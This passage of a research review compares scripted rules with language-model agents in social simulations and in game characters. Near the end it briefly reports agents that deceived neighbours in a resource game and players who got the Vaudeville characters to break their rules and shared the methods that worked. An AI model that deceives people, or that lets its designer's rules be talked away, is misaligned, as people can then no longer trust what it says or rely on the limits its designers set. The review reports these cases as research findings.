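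Models also did badly at flocking, which requires exact angles. Both the rules and the models scored lowest on a simulation of opinions, partly because the measure counts the clusters of opinion at the end. A run that ends with four clusters instead of three is therefore off by a third.

#### What the Schelling scores measure

Schelling's model had some of the highest and most uniform scores, but they are poor measures of segregation. They depend on two numbers, the count of satisfied residents at the start and at the end. The starting count is fixed before any agent acts, so rules and language models can differ on it only by chance. A language model that got the final count wrong by 10% would still score about 0.93. Neither count measures how segregated the grid became, because everyone can be satisfied on a grid of small clusters or one with two solid halves. The rumour model has a similar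 flaw, since one of its two measures is the number of people connected to the network, which no agent's decision can change.

A separate test followed Schelling's model step by step, with 400 residents and a threshold of 3/8. (The stated grid of 20 by 20 cells would leave no empty cell to move to, so one of these figures may be wrong.) When the language model received only the statistics that the rule uses, all residents were satisfied by step 12, following the same course as under the rule. Another version of the prompt described the neighbourhood in words and gave each resident a cost of moving, some patience and some confidence in the status quo. Those residents took until step 18 to be satisfied and ended up just as segregated.

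The match at step 12 is unsurprising, because a model that is given the share of similar neighbours has little to do except decide whether it is high enough. The delay to step 18 suggests that the model took the extra considerations into account. But a rule could also cause a delay, with one more line of code that makes residents wait through a few unhappy steps before moving. The test didn't include such a rule, so it doesn't show that the delay required a language model.

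#### Other versions of Schelling's model

An independent test replaced an even smaller part of the model. In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026) gave a language model to one agent out of about 320 and used it only to judge which neighbours were similar. Blue agents introduced themselves with "Sky is beautiful" and red ones with "Fire is beautiful". The language model read these sentences and, for each neighbour, called a function that added one to the count of either similar or different neighbours. Ordinary code then determined whether the agent was happy and moved it if not.

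The share of happy agents rose from about 65% to nearly 100% within 60 steps both with and without the language model, and t-tests showed no difference. Twenty simulations took about 2 seconds with rules alone and about two and a half hours (8,917 seconds) when one agent used the language model. At that speed, simulations in which every agent used a language model would take about a month.

The lack of a difference is weak evidence that the language model classified its neighbours correctly. One agent makes up 0.3% of the population, and the estimates were only precise to within several percentage points, so an agent that classified its neighbours at random would probably not have made a detectable difference. The preliminary checks are more informative. Blando and colleagues tested four sizes of the Qwen3.5 model on short messages. When the two smallest played a red agent who dislikes other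 colours and received a message saying that the sky is beautiful and the fire is not, they wrongly classified the speaker as similar every time. The second smallest also got stuck when it had to classify three neighbours at once. The two larger models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, passed every check.

A better measure for such tests is the *dissimilarity index*, which records segregation directly:

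*D* = ½ Σ |*x*<sub>i</sub> − *y*<sub>i</sub>|,

where *x*<sub>i</sub> is the share of one group's members who live in district *i*, and *y*<sub>i</sub> is the same share for the other group. If 80% of Black households and 20% of White households live in one district and the rest live in another, *D* is ½ × (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6. This means that 60% of either group would have to move to spread both groups evenly. When the developers of *Eco3S* (2026), another simulation system, rebuilt Schelling's model with agents driven by a language model, the index rose from 0.29 to 0.74. The average share of similar neighbours rose from 53% to 75%. Language models can therefore reproduce Schelling's main result on a measure that actually captures it, at least when a similarity threshold still tells the agents when to move.

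### Opinion leaders with a model, followers with a formula

A designer simulating a population of thousands may want to pay for a language model only where it matters most. Mou, Wei and Huang (2024) tried this in *Unveiling the Truth and Facilitating Change* with a hybrid called HiSim. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt HiSim in SocioVerse2 and present the 2024 results as one of their case studies.

The simulations cover three American protest movements on Twitter: MeToo, the response to the overturning of *Roe v. Wade*, and Black Lives Matter. Each simulation has 1,000 users based on real accounts. GPT-3.5 controls the 300 most influential and active users. It reads a user's profile, past tweets, timeline and the latest news, then chooses whether to post, retweet, reply, like a tweet or do nothing, and writes any text needed. The other 700 users are each represented only by their attitude to the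 movement, a number between −1 and 1 that a formula updates.

In the simplest of the five formulas tested, called bounded confidence, a user is influenced only by people who already roughly agree:

new *a*<sub>i</sub> = *a*<sub>i</sub> + α(*a*<sub>j</sub> − *a*<sub>i</sub>), if |*a*<sub>j</sub> − *a*<sub>i</sub>| < ε.

For MeToo, the best settings were α = 0.1 and ε = 0.3. With these, a user at 0.2 who hears from someone at 0.4 moves to 0.22, but someone at 0.8 has no effect. To connect the two groups of users, a language model labels each core user's message as supportive, neutral or opposed, and a sentiment program rates its intensity. The result is a number that enters the formula like any other attitude. Influence goes only from the 300 core users to the 700 others.

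Mou and colleagues tuned the formulas on one week of each movement and tested them on another, which they simulated as 14 steps of 12 hours. The table shows the correlation between the average simulated attitude and the average attitude in the real tweets. In each cell, the first number is for a population run entirely on the formula, and the second is for the hybrid.

| Formula for ordinary users | MeToo | Roe v. Wade | Black Lives Matter |
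|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded confidence | 0.48 → 0.70 | −0.78 → 0.36 | −0.44 → 0.12 |
| Hegselmann–Krause (averages all similar users) | 0.03 → 0.65 | −0.75 → −0.08 | −0.30 → −0.24 |
| Relative agreement (influence depends on overlap) | −0.07 → 0.72 | 0.08 → 0.43 | 0.27 → 0.61 |
| Social judgement (distant opinions repel) | 0.20 → 0.63 | 0.62 → 0.66 | 0.45 → 0.52 |
| Lorenz (messages can also reinforce an attitude) | −0.47 → 0.61 | 0.73 → 0.76 | 0.44 → 0.51 |

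The hybrid did better in all 15 pairings, often by a lot. But in six of them, it did worse than the best formula for that movement did without a language model. For *Roe v. Wade*, the Lorenz formula alone beat four of the five hybrids. The choice of formula therefore mattered at least as much as adding the model.

Correlation also ignores the level of the attitudes, so a simulated series that rises and falls in step with the real one can get a perfect score even if it is always too high. On Mou and colleagues' measure of the level, the hybrid was further from the real average than the plain formula in 8 of the 15 pairings. They attribute the overestimates to the model's tendency to write messages with a clear stance.

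The better correlations may have a simpler explanation, which is that only the core users receive news. In the *Roe v. Wade* scenario, for example, they learn of the ruling at the start and of arrests at protests near the end. A population that runs entirely on a formula cannot react to such events. If the researchers had nudged the formula slightly in the right direction whenever news arrived, it might have followed the real trend equally well. A fair test of the model's contribution would include that version.

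The result also depends somewhat on the sampling temperature, which is zero in the table. At a temperature of 1, the hybrid's correlation for MeToo with bounded confidence fell from 0.70 to 0.44, below the plain formula's 0.48, while the Lorenz hybrid's correlation for *Roe v. Wade* rose from 0.76 to 0.88. The hybrid still did better in 14 of the 15 pairings. To save money, Mou and colleagues generated the core users' messages once per event and reused them in repeated runs, so the averages don't reflect most of the variation that comes from the model.

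The hybrid's main advantage is its low cost. Simulating an event cost about 20 to 30 dollars, nearly all of it for the 300 core users, and adding ordinary users cost almost nothing.

#### High accuracy and low F1

Mou and colleagues also tested how well the model simulated individual core users. They gave it the context in which a real person had tweeted and compared its response with the person's own. The model matched the person's stance 90% to 97% of the time, but its F1 scores were only 0.34 to 0.37, where 1 is perfect.

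The two figures differ because 2,166 of the 2,214 real MeToo responses were supportive, while only 33 were neutral and 15 opposed. An agent that always answered "support" would have been right 98% of the time. For each stance, F1 combines how often the model was right when it gave that answer with what share of the real cases it found. The average then gives all three stances equal weight. The same agent would score almost 1 for support and 0 for the other two, which averages to 0.33.

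The counts of real responses are enough to calculate how well such an agent would have done. The same calculation works for the choice between posting and retweeting, since most of the real responses were retweets.

| Movement | Stance, model | Stance, always "support" | Action, model | Action, always retweet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeToo | 96.8% | 97.8% | 73.1% | 80.9% |
| Roe v. Wade | 94.3% | 98.1% | 66.7% | 93.5% |
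| Black Lives Matter | 89.9% | 96.2% | 78.0% | 91.3% |

A one-line rule would have beaten the language model in every row. Mou and colleagues conclude that the model captures core users' stances effectively, but on this evidence it hardly distinguished the few dissenters from everyone else. GPT-3.5 also labelled the stances of the real tweets, although a manual check agreed with about 93% of its labels. A current model might be considerably better at spotting dissenters.

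### Households in Chicago

For their most realistic comparison, Zhang and colleagues moved from Schelling's grid to the 781 census tracts of Chicago. They represented the city's 2.7 million residents with 19,235 weighted households of 241 types, which differ in race, income, family and kind of neighbourhood. As in the simulation of New York during the pandemic, similar agents share calls to the language model (here DeepSeek-V3), but one run still takes about 275,000 calls.

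Each simulation started from the 2010 census, but with 15% of households moved to random tracts. This lowered the dissimilarity index for Black and White residents from 0.835 to about 0.72. The simulations tested whether the households' own moves would restore the city's real level of segregation within 15 steps.

At each step, the model judged how satisfied a household was with its tract, considering racial composition, housing costs, schools, safety, transport, social ties and jobs. If the household was dissatisfied, the model evaluated other tracts. Code limited how many households of each race could move and how many could enter a tract. It also filtered destinations by a cap on the household's own racial group.

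| Pair of groups | After the random moves | After 15 steps | 2010 census |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and White | 0.716 | 0.782 | 0.835 |
| Hispanic and White | 0.500 | 0.577 | 0.608 |
| Asian and White | 0.423 | 0.435 | 0.434 |

The households reversed about 55% of the drop in the Black–White index and 71% of the drop in the Hispanic–White index. The Asian–White index started close to the census value and ended almost equal to it.

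Zhang and colleagues then simulated the same city with five rules in place of the model. The table compares the results for Black and White residents.

| How households decide | Index after 15 steps | Difference from census |
|---|---|---|
| Random reassignment | about 0.05 | −0.79 |
| Schelling's rule, random nearby destination | 0.743 | −0.092 |
| Schelling's rule, best nearby destination | 0.788 | −0.047 |
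| Separate thresholds for each group | 0.875 | +0.040 |
| Weighted sum of several factors | 0.839 | +0.004 |
| Language model | 0.782 | −0.053 |

On this index alone, three of the five rules came closer to the census than the language model. Across all three indices, however, Zhang and colleagues report that only the model brought the two larger gaps towards the census without pushing the third too far, and that the separate thresholds and the weighted sum both produced too much segregation between Asian and White residents. The number of households moving also fell under the model, from about 1,050 in the first step to 250 in the last, whereas every rule kept moving as many as the limits allowed.

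The weighted sum is the fairest comparison with the model because it uses many of the same considerations, with the same weights for each type of household. Its failure on the Asian–White index is therefore some evidence that the model combined these considerations more realistically. The conditions may not have been equal, though. The rules had the same limits on moves and arrivals, but Zhang and colleagues mention the ceiling on a household's own group only for the model. Such a ceiling would prevent excessive segregation, which is the error the rules made.

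#### What the ablations reveal

Three ablations on a connected area of 218 tracts show where the model's results came from.

- Without racial information in the prompt, the Black–White index fell by 0.033. In matched runs with that information, it rose by 0.110.
- Without the limits on mobility, segregation overshot the census values.
- With the other features of the tracts, such as safety and schools, shuffled at random, about 60% of the recovery remained.

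The second result matters most for the comparison with rules. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the limits determine where the process stops. Much of the realism in the final numbers therefore comes from these scripted limits, and the model alone would have made the simulated city more segregated than the real one.

The first result is less informative because households that know nothing about race have little reason to sort themselves by it. A rule without that information would also fail.

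Zhang and colleagues also point to the reasons the model wrote for its decisions. One White family's explanation mentions "demographic familiarity (White residents below preferred threshold)", while Asian households put schools first. The researchers argue that these differences between groups arose without any hand-coded preference rule. However, they gave the model an ideal percentage of own-group neighbours and a set of weights for each type of household, taken from nine sociological studies, so the explanations may show only that the model used these inputs.

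#### The right index with the wrong map

A simulation can match a city's overall dissimilarity index even if it segregates the wrong tracts. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the racial shares of individual tracts with the census and report an *R*² of 0.79, where 1 would be a perfect match. They present this as evidence that the simulation also reproduced the geography of segregation.

The result looks less impressive beside the starting map, for which the paper gives no figure. At the start, 85% of households were still in the tracts where the census recorded them. If the other 15% were spread evenly, each tract's racial shares would have moved only 15% of the way towards the city average, which implies an *R*² of about 0.98. The same assumption predicts a starting Black–White index of 0.85 × 0.835 = 0.71, close to the actual 0.716. This rough calculation ignores chance differences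 between tracts, but it suggests that the moves restored the city's overall segregation while making the map less accurate. Households seem to have found tracts with more people like themselves without returning to their original tracts.

### Rules and models against real outcomes

Two other case studies in SocioVerse2 contain smaller comparisons, and both use real records as the standard. In one, 300 simulated manufacturers answer a monthly survey, and their answers produce a forecast of an American index of factory activity. Zhang and colleagues compared the language model with a twin that used mechanical thresholds, and neither was clearly better across 32 months after the model's training data ended. The model's average error was 0.892 points, compared with 0.940 for the twin and 0.894 for a forecast of no change. The twin correctly predicted whether the index would rise or fall 65.5%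 of the time and the model 58.6%, a difference of only two months.

The other case study simulates companies bidding to supply drugs to Chinese hospitals. In earlier work that Zhang and colleagues cite, bidders driven by a language model matched the historical winners with 66% accuracy, compared with 64% for hand-written rules. Bidders that had learned a strategy by trial and error in the simulation reached 75%.

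### What a list of actions leaves out

In nearly all of these comparisons, the language model had to choose from the same kinds of action as the rule. This makes the comparison fair, but it means the tests compared rules with bounded agents. A household in Chicago could only stay or move, whereas an agent free to generate its own actions might have organised its neighbours, lied to a landlord or taken in a cousin. The results therefore can't show whether free agents would have led to the same segregation.

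Agents with more freedom can do things that rule-based agents cannot. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) ran a game about shared natural resources with both kinds of agent. The rule-based players had fixed preferences about what to produce and whom to attack. The language-model players could also announce their next attack, and some of them deceived their neighbours even without explicit permission to lie. Comparing only production and attacks would not have revealed this deception.

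*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) comes closer to comparing free agents with structured ones. Its agents had to pair up, for example as workers and employers. In one version they negotiated freely, while in others each agent ranked its possible partners and a fixed procedure made the matches. In deferred acceptance, a well-known procedure of this kind, applicants apply to their first choice, and each employer provisionally keeps the best applicant and rejects the rest. Rejected applicants then apply to their next choice, and this repeats until none of them has anywhere left to apply. If the rankings are honest, no worker and employer will both prefer each other to the matches they received.

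The fixed procedures generally produced more stable and efficient matches than free negotiation. This is evidence that structure makes the collective result more orderly, but not that the result is more realistic, since real people also negotiate badly. The agents reported their preferences honestly much more often than human participants did in comparable experiments. A script can work better in a simulation than among people because the agents follow its logic more faithfully.

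Even a close match with human results for a whole group can hide such differences. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared simulated players with records of people in cooperation games. The simulated groups reproduced how cooperation developed over time, but the players varied less than people do and responded differently to how many of their neighbours cooperated. Replacing some players with agents that chose at random brought the group closer to the human data on some measures. Random agents are not realistic people, so a better match for the group is weak evidence that its members decide as people do.

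## Scripted and improvised characters in games

A game character has to work for the person playing, but it doesn't have to match records of how people behave. A believable character isn't necessarily an enjoyable one, and a shopkeeper with three stock jokes may make a game more fun than one who makes lifelike small talk. Most studies of players measure some blend of believability and enjoyment.

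### Two prompts for one detective game

In *Symbolically Scaffolded Play*, Figueiredo and Elumeze (2025) describe *The Interview*, a detective game they built around three characters run by GPT-4o. The player is applying for a job as a homicide detective and has to investigate a simulated murder. The player speaks aloud to question two suspects and to discuss theories with the interviewer, a senior detective who supplies the facts of the case. One suspect, Sarah, is the murderer and has manipulated her lover, Mark, into confessing.

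The researchers wrote two kinds of prompt. The tight one specified each character's traits, way of speaking and rules of behaviour, and came with a full file of background facts. Part of it reads like a state machine, in which Mark starts out anxious and turns defensive at phrases such as "you're lying". The loose prompt gave only a general description of each role and personality.

Ten university students played both versions for about half an hour each, without knowing what differed. Five started with the tight version. After each session they rated 28 statements from 1 to 5, covering believability, engagement, consistency and technical trouble. Ratings did not differ reliably on any statement, and the overall averages were 4.28 for the tight version and 4.07 for the loose one (*p* = 0.36).

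The study had little chance of finding a difference in any single statement. With 28 statements, a few will differ by chance, so Figueiredo and Elumeze applied a correction that required at least one to reach *p* < 0.05/28, or about 0.0018. They used two tests. With ten players, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test can't give a *p*-value below 2/2¹⁰, or about 0.0020, even if all ten favour the same version. The t-test could have met the threshold, but only with a very large difference.

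The overall average is hard to interpret too, because it combines believability, enjoyment and technical trouble, and a gain in one can cancel a loss in another. Players called the tight version "steady" and "accurate" but sometimes "on-rails", and the loose one "livelier" but sometimes confusing. They noticed repetitive or unnatural content more in the tight version (3.43 against 2.57), but also lost track of time slightly more in it (4.10 against 3.67). Taken at face value, the tight characters were less believable but at least as absorbing. These differences could easily be due to chance, though, and averages of 3.43 and 2.57 imply that only seven players rated the statement about repetitive or unnatural content.

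Basic usability may have mattered more than either prompt. One player kept overlooking the instruction to press a button before talking. The extra material in the tight prompt also slowed replies, with delays of about three seconds. This could have offset any benefit from steadier characters.

### A stricter structure for the same characters

Figueiredo and Elumeze then redesigned the tight version so that code looks up facts relevant to the player's remark, selects the traits and rules that apply to the character's current state, and puts only these into a fixed template. They gave the old and new versions 60 prepared remarks, 20 per character, and had GPT-4o rate the replies from 1 to 4. This test compared one script with a stricter one and did not include loosely prompted characters.

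| Rating | Tight prompt | Stricter structure |
|---|---|---|
| Variation, all characters | 3.08 | 2.83 |
| Relevance, all characters | 3.28 | 2.93 |
| Freedom from contradictions, all characters | 3.33 | 3.17 |
| Variation, one suspect | 3.20 | 2.75 |
| Relevance, one suspect | 3.50 | 2.85 |

Figueiredo and Elumeze report that the stricter structure made the interviewer more stable but the suspect less spontaneous. The paper is inconsistent about which suspect this was, but its summary suggests it was Mark. They conclude that how much scripting a character needs depends on its role.

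This is plausible, because the player can't trust the evidence if the interviewer gives two different times of death, whereas Mark may just be lying if he contradicts himself, which suits a man who has made a false confession. Suspects can't improvise everything, though, because the player can catch Sarah in a lie only if the facts about that night stay fixed. Figueiredo and Elumeze propose giving each suspect a fixed alibi, a list of facts they must not reveal, and an evasiveness score between 0 and 1 that falls when the player builds rapport. They haven't tested this design with players.

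The evidence that role matters is weak. The paper gives no separate scores for the interviewer. If the suspect's scores belong to Mark alone, the overall averages imply that the other two characters together also scored slightly lower on variation (from 3.02 to 2.87) and relevance (from 3.17 to 2.97). The stricter structure may have made every character less varied, and the researchers may have counted this as stability in the interviewer and as a loss in the suspect. That may be sound judgement about storytelling, but the ratings don't establish it.

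Retrieval and structure also changed together, so retrieving the wrong facts could have lowered relevance even if the structure did not. The model that played the characters was also the only judge. It may favour regular, well-structured text, but that bias would have helped the stricter version, which scored lower. More importantly, no people rated whether the replies were believable or fun. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) rightly warns against reading these results as effects on players' experience.

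### Typing a reply or choosing one

In a much larger experiment, *The Double-Edged Sword of Open-Ended Interaction* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared improvised characters with fully scripted ones. 130 players, mostly in their early twenties, were randomly assigned to two groups of 65, which played different versions of a game about a new student who organises a campus festival. One group chose from preset options and received scripted replies. The other typed whatever they liked, and GPT-4.1-mini wrote the replies.

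The second version was still partly scripted. To win over a partner for later tasks, players had to raise a character's favourability from 20 to 100. The model proposed a change after each message, with a suggested range of −5 to 15, so players would normally need at least six messages.

After seven tasks, the players rated the whole game on scales from 1 to 7. The last column of the table gives Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation.

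| Measure | Scripted | Improvised | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort of expressing oneself | 3.60 | 4.75 | 0.88 |
| Sense of autonomy | 5.07 | 5.74 | 0.62 |
| Uncertainty about the response | 3.46 | 4.17 | 0.53 |
| Usability | 6.10 | 5.41 | −0.87 |
| Trust | 5.85 | 5.47 | −0.41 |
| Social presence | 5.40 | 5.48 | 0.08 |
| Overall experience | 5.82 | 5.65 | −0.23 |
| Preference and satisfaction | 5.74 | 5.45 | −0.29 |

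The first five differences are statistically significant and the last three are not. Improvised characters made players feel freer, but players had to work harder, were less sure how to get the response they wanted, and found the game less usable.

Social presence is the closest of these measures to believability, since it measures whether players felt they were dealing with a real, responsive character. The two versions scored almost the same on it. In both groups, players most often named the negotiation over funding as the moment a character felt most present (19 players with the script and 17 without). The situation may have contributed more to believability than how the game produced its lines.

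None of the measures tests enjoyment alone. The score for overall experience also covers concentration and feeling capable, and the score for preference and satisfaction is probably closer to a measure of enjoyment. Both scores were slightly higher with the script. For overall experience, the 95% confidence interval for *d* is roughly −0.57 to 0.12, so improvisation may have made the experience moderately worse but is unlikely to have made it much better.

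Hsu and colleagues also estimated that greater autonomy added about 0.16 points to overall experience, while lower trust subtracted 0.19 and lower usability subtracted 0.40. This suggests that players would like improvised characters more if the characters were easier to use. The causal evidence is weak, however, because players gave all these ratings at the same time, and someone who enjoyed the game might have rated everything generously.

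#### The part played by the task

After each task, players also rated their cognitive load, meaning the mental effort, time pressure and frustration they felt. Improvised characters increased this load in all seven tasks, but by very different amounts.

| Task | Scripted | Improvised | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating a promotional image | 3.0 | 5.1 | 2.1 |
| Building a relationship | 3.3 | 4.2 | 0.9 |
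| Collecting and delivering assignments | 4.5 | 5.1 | 0.6 |
| Casual chat | 3.2 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| Placing boxes with a partner | 3.8 | 4.3 | 0.5 |
| Negotiating a budget | 5.3 | 5.7 | 0.4 |
| Finding a missing key | 5.2 | 5.6 | 0.4 |

The promotional image accounts for 38% of the total increase. Describing a picture in words takes more thought than choosing its features from a list, but both groups rated the experience of this task equally, at 5.13. In the scripted group, 21 of the 65 players said preset options suited this task least, mainly because the options limited their creativity or left no challenge.

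Extra effort is therefore not always a drawback in a game. *What Can I Do for You* (2026), a study of companions in a virtual-reality puzzle game, also supports this. According to the survey, its 24 players reported the lowest workload when the companion played on its own, but this also reduced their immersion and enjoyment.

Players of the improvised version thought free text suited casual chat and relationships best and the box task worst, mostly because a few fixed instructions would have been enough for that task. Players of the scripted version thought preset options worked best for the investigation and the negotiation. Hsu and colleagues recommend choosing the type of character to fit the task. This seems sensible, but everyone did the tasks in the same order, so practice or fatigue could have affected the comparison.

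The larger problem is that the two versions differed in both the way players communicated and the source of the replies, so much of the extra effort may come from typing rather than from the language model. Scripted and model-driven characters can both accept typed sentences or offer a menu. ELIZA, for example, was scripted but accepted typed sentences.

*Exploring Presence in Interactions with LLM-Driven NPCs* (Christiansen, Hollensberg and colleagues, 2024) compared two versions of a murder mystery game with model-driven characters. The versions differed only in input: players spoke aloud in one and used dialogue boxes in the other. Social presence was similar in both. Players felt more immersed when they spoke, but they also found it overwhelming. The input method can evidently change how demanding and absorbing a game is without making its characters more believable.

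### Results that favour open dialogue

Improvised dialogue did better in two other experiments. *Open-Ended NPC Dialogue Favors Casual Players* (Ploug, Rimer and colleagues, 2025) tested four versions of a role-playing game with 64 players. The dialogue was either fixed, rephrased by a model, partly generated or fully open. Open dialogue led to significantly longer conversations and higher engagement, particularly among casual players.

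A long conversation may mean that players enjoyed talking, or that they needed more turns to get what they wanted. *Quest of Aivengarde* (2026), a fuller report on the same 64 players, adds that the open conversations were more natural, which is closer to believability than length is. The advantage for casual players may not generalize, since Hsu and colleagues found no reliable link between how often people played games and how they experienced improvised characters.

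The other experiment, GenFlora, tested two features of a farming game separately. One was character dialogue that responded to players and to items the game had generated, and the other was a working function for those items. As summarised in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, 72 players tried versions with and without these features, and each feature increased presence, autonomy and enjoyment. This is better evidence that responsive dialogue can make a game more fun, although the tasks were short and unresponsive dialogue is easier to improve on than a well-written set of options.

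Working functions matter because a character can easily discuss actions that the game can't carry out. In a Minecraft study that the survey also describes, 28 players worked with two characters run by GPT-4. Players sometimes had to describe things that the characters couldn't perceive, and only 25% finished the whole quest. Similarly, in *Elsewise* (2026), a study of people writing open-ended interactive stories, one of the writers said that a player can talk to a chatbot forever while "there is no plot progression".

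### What 42 studies compared and measured

Few studies directly compare model-driven game characters with scripted ones. *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (Mian, Bradbury and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 42 papers on model-driven game characters and similar agents. Only seven compared them with scripted dialogue or static characters. Nineteen used ablations, which show whether one model-driven design works better than another, and sixteen had no comparison.

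The papers have no common measure of believability. Some used questionnaires on game experience or usability, while others counted completed tasks or measured the overlap between a character's words and a reference text. A character that completes 85% of its tasks can't be ranked against one with an average experience rating of 3.8. The user studies were also small, typically with 25 to 30 people. The review therefore can't establish whether players generally find model-driven characters more believable or enjoyable than scripted ones.

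#### Consistency and delay

Mian and colleagues report that model-driven characters routinely contradict themselves within a session and fail to carry the story over to the next. None of the reviewed designs kept a character coherent across many sessions. In *It depends on where AI is used* (2026), a study of attitudes to AI in games, players credited model-driven characters with freedom and immersion but complained of illogical and inconsistent replies.

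A script can help keep a character's statements consistent with the state of the game. The survey describes a coach that talks to players between and during competitive matches. When the developers only prompted the model, human reviewers judged that its statements matched the state of the game in 20.0% of sessions. The figure was 26.5% for an agent that could call tools, and 83.5% when coded rules made the decisions that depended on the state of the game. The scripted coach also began its answers after 1.5 seconds on average, compared with 6.1 seconds for the agent with tools. These results don't show whether players enjoyed the scripted coach more.

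Most of the papers in Mian and colleagues' review treat delay as a concern, but only seven give figures. Large models running in the cloud took between 2.6 and 15 seconds to reply. In the slowest game, 40% of participants named the delay as a problem. The models are now old, so delays in current games may be shorter.

The survey cites a study of 34 players in which slow delivery throughout a reply did more harm than a wait before it began. In *The Interview*, speech starts as soon as the model has finished a sentence, which probably helps only if the following sentences arrive in time.

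Fourteen papers used smaller models to save time or computing power, but none measured how much this reduced quality. Three had the model write material before the game started. In one of these, the model writes each line in several emotional tones, and a simple algorithm picks among them during play, learning from the player's reactions. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which a script limits the situation and the model writes the line. The choice takes less than a second and designers can approve every line in advance, but the character can only say lines written before the game.

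#### Cost and designers' control

No paper in the review measured the cost of running such characters for a large audience. Mian and colleagues imagine a million daily players having 50 exchanges each, which would generate 50 million model calls a day. At a hypothetical tenth of a cent per call, that would cost $50,000 a day, whereas a scripted line costs almost nothing to repeat.

Designers mostly control these characters by writing instructions. Of the 42 papers, 38 used prompt templates and 27 added rules for the output, but only five gave designers a dedicated authoring tool and only two had a separate safeguard that checks the character while the game runs. Players of the mystery game *Vaudeville* deliberately got its characters to break their rules and shared the methods that worked. Some players may have found this more fun than solving the mystery, but it ruins the characters' believability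 and the designer's control.

Mian and colleagues consider hybrids the clearest route to commercial use, although only two of the papers they reviewed tested them. A more recent example is PUBG Ally, an AI teammate in a shooting game that had a public test in June 2026. A language model handles conversation and overall direction, while a behaviour tree, a hand-written hierarchy of conditions and actions, controls movements and urgent reactions. Among verified players who answered a questionnaire, positive responses about recommending Ally exceeded negative ones by 25.1 percentage points. Many players evidently liked having it on their team, but there was no scripted teammate for comparison, and players can find a teammate useful even if it doesn't seem like a person.

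## The dispute over whether freer agents are more realistic

Simulated societies are meant to help researchers understand real ones, whereas players can enjoy a game teammate that resembles no real person. Researchers disagree about whether giving simulated agents more freedom makes them more realistic. Some want to remove as much of the script as possible. Critics reply that free agents are too alike to represent a population, or that their conversations are too detailed to explain anything. Others think arguing about freedom is of little use until someone compares the agents with people.

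### The case for open-ended societies

Chen, Badshah and colleagues (2025) argue in *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate* for giving agents much more freedom. They say that most simulations give agents a predefined task in a closed world and score them on narrow measures. Such simulations rarely show coalitions forming, institutions breaking down or a culture drifting, because agents can't do much that the designer didn't anticipate. If customers at the forge can only ask for credit or offer a day's work, they will never set up a village fund for repairs.

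Chen and colleagues want scenarios that keep changing, agents and environments that reshape each other, and agents that can revise their own roles and norms. They call unpredictability "a feature to be embraced". They would even investigate hallucinations and memory failures, because these can reveal a mistaken assumption in the design.

Chen and colleagues are right that a closed list of actions rules out new institutions. But an open list only makes new norms possible, and those that appear may not be ones that people would develop. Chen and colleagues ran no experiment, and they acknowledge that researchers still need good ways to evaluate unexpected behaviour. They also want open-ended simulations to become the leading testbed for adaptive AI. This goal differs from simulating people realistically, because an agent that invents a strategy no human would think of does well on such a test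 but represents people poorly.

Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, mention reports that tens of thousands of free agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents only, developed forms of government, token economies and a religion. These results are hard to interpret because the models were trained on a great deal of text about governments and religions. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, call this problem data leakage, meaning that a pattern that seems to emerge from the agents' interaction may be one that the model learned from published research. One could test for it by changing the situation so that the familiar pattern no longer makes sense. If the agents still produce the pattern, they are probably repeating something the model learned in training.

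Li and Tao also argue that removing structure moves assumptions into the prompts, the software and the order in which agents act, where they are harder to check, rather than removing them. Suppose the blacksmith raises his prices and the code adds the news to every villager's prompt. Nobody wrote a rule that all villagers hear the news at once, but adding it to every prompt has that effect, so the simulation can't show how the news spreads.

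### Agreeable agents and the average persona

The main argument against free agents is that they behave too much alike. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* that language models tend to act as an "average persona", giving typical responses and leaving out much of the variation among people. They distinguish the mean of a group's behaviour from its variance, or spread, because a simulation can get the mean right but the variance wrong.

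Their clearest example is a game in which each player tries to guess two thirds of the average guess. GPT-4 and human players favoured the same numbers (33, 50 and 66), but GPT-4 picked other numbers much less often than people did. In an evacuation simulation, agents with different personas differed somewhat as groups, but individuals took surprisingly similar routes.

#### Where the sameness comes from

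Wu and colleagues attribute the average persona to training models to predict text, which they say rewards common expressions and suppresses rare ones. This seems doubtful as stated. If 10% of writers refuse a request in some situation, a model predicts best by giving refusal a probability of 10%. A model can still fail to distinguish people when the text gives few clues about who is writing, or when the training data contains little from some groups.

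The later stages of training are probably a bigger cause. In preference training, raters compare possible answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. If 60% of raters prefer the polite answer, a model that maximises their approval may give it nearly every time. Taillandier and colleagues cite evidence from several open models that instruction tuning and preference training narrow the range of behaviour. They also describe the resulting agents as agreeable, avoiding confrontation, suppressing partisan or hostile behaviour, and reaching a polite consensus that real people might not. According to the work they cite, this affects what agents do as well as what they say.

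Language-model agents are not always agreeable, and they can behave alike without being so. Wu and colleagues describe three studies of cooperation that seem to conflict. In one, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 kept cooperating with partners who defected up to 30% of the time. In another, models permanently stopped cooperating after a betrayal. In the third, most models greedily used up a shared resource. The studies used different games and models, so their results don't strictly contradict one another, but they show that a model that is courteous in conversation can still act ruthlessly in a game.

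#### How sameness changes a crowd

Too little variety can change the collective result even when the average agent is right. The sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold models, which Wu and colleagues cite, show how. Suppose 100 villagers are considering a boycott of the blacksmith. The first will join regardless, the second will join once one other person has, the third once two others have, and so on up to the last, who needs 99. The first villager's joining brings in the second, those two bring in the third, and so on until all 100 take part.

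The average villager in this example needs 49.5 others to join first. If every agent were that average villager, the boycott would never start because nobody would go first. The same would happen if the agents varied only between 25 and 74. A researcher who checked only the mean would find an exact match and wrongly conclude that the blacksmith was safe.

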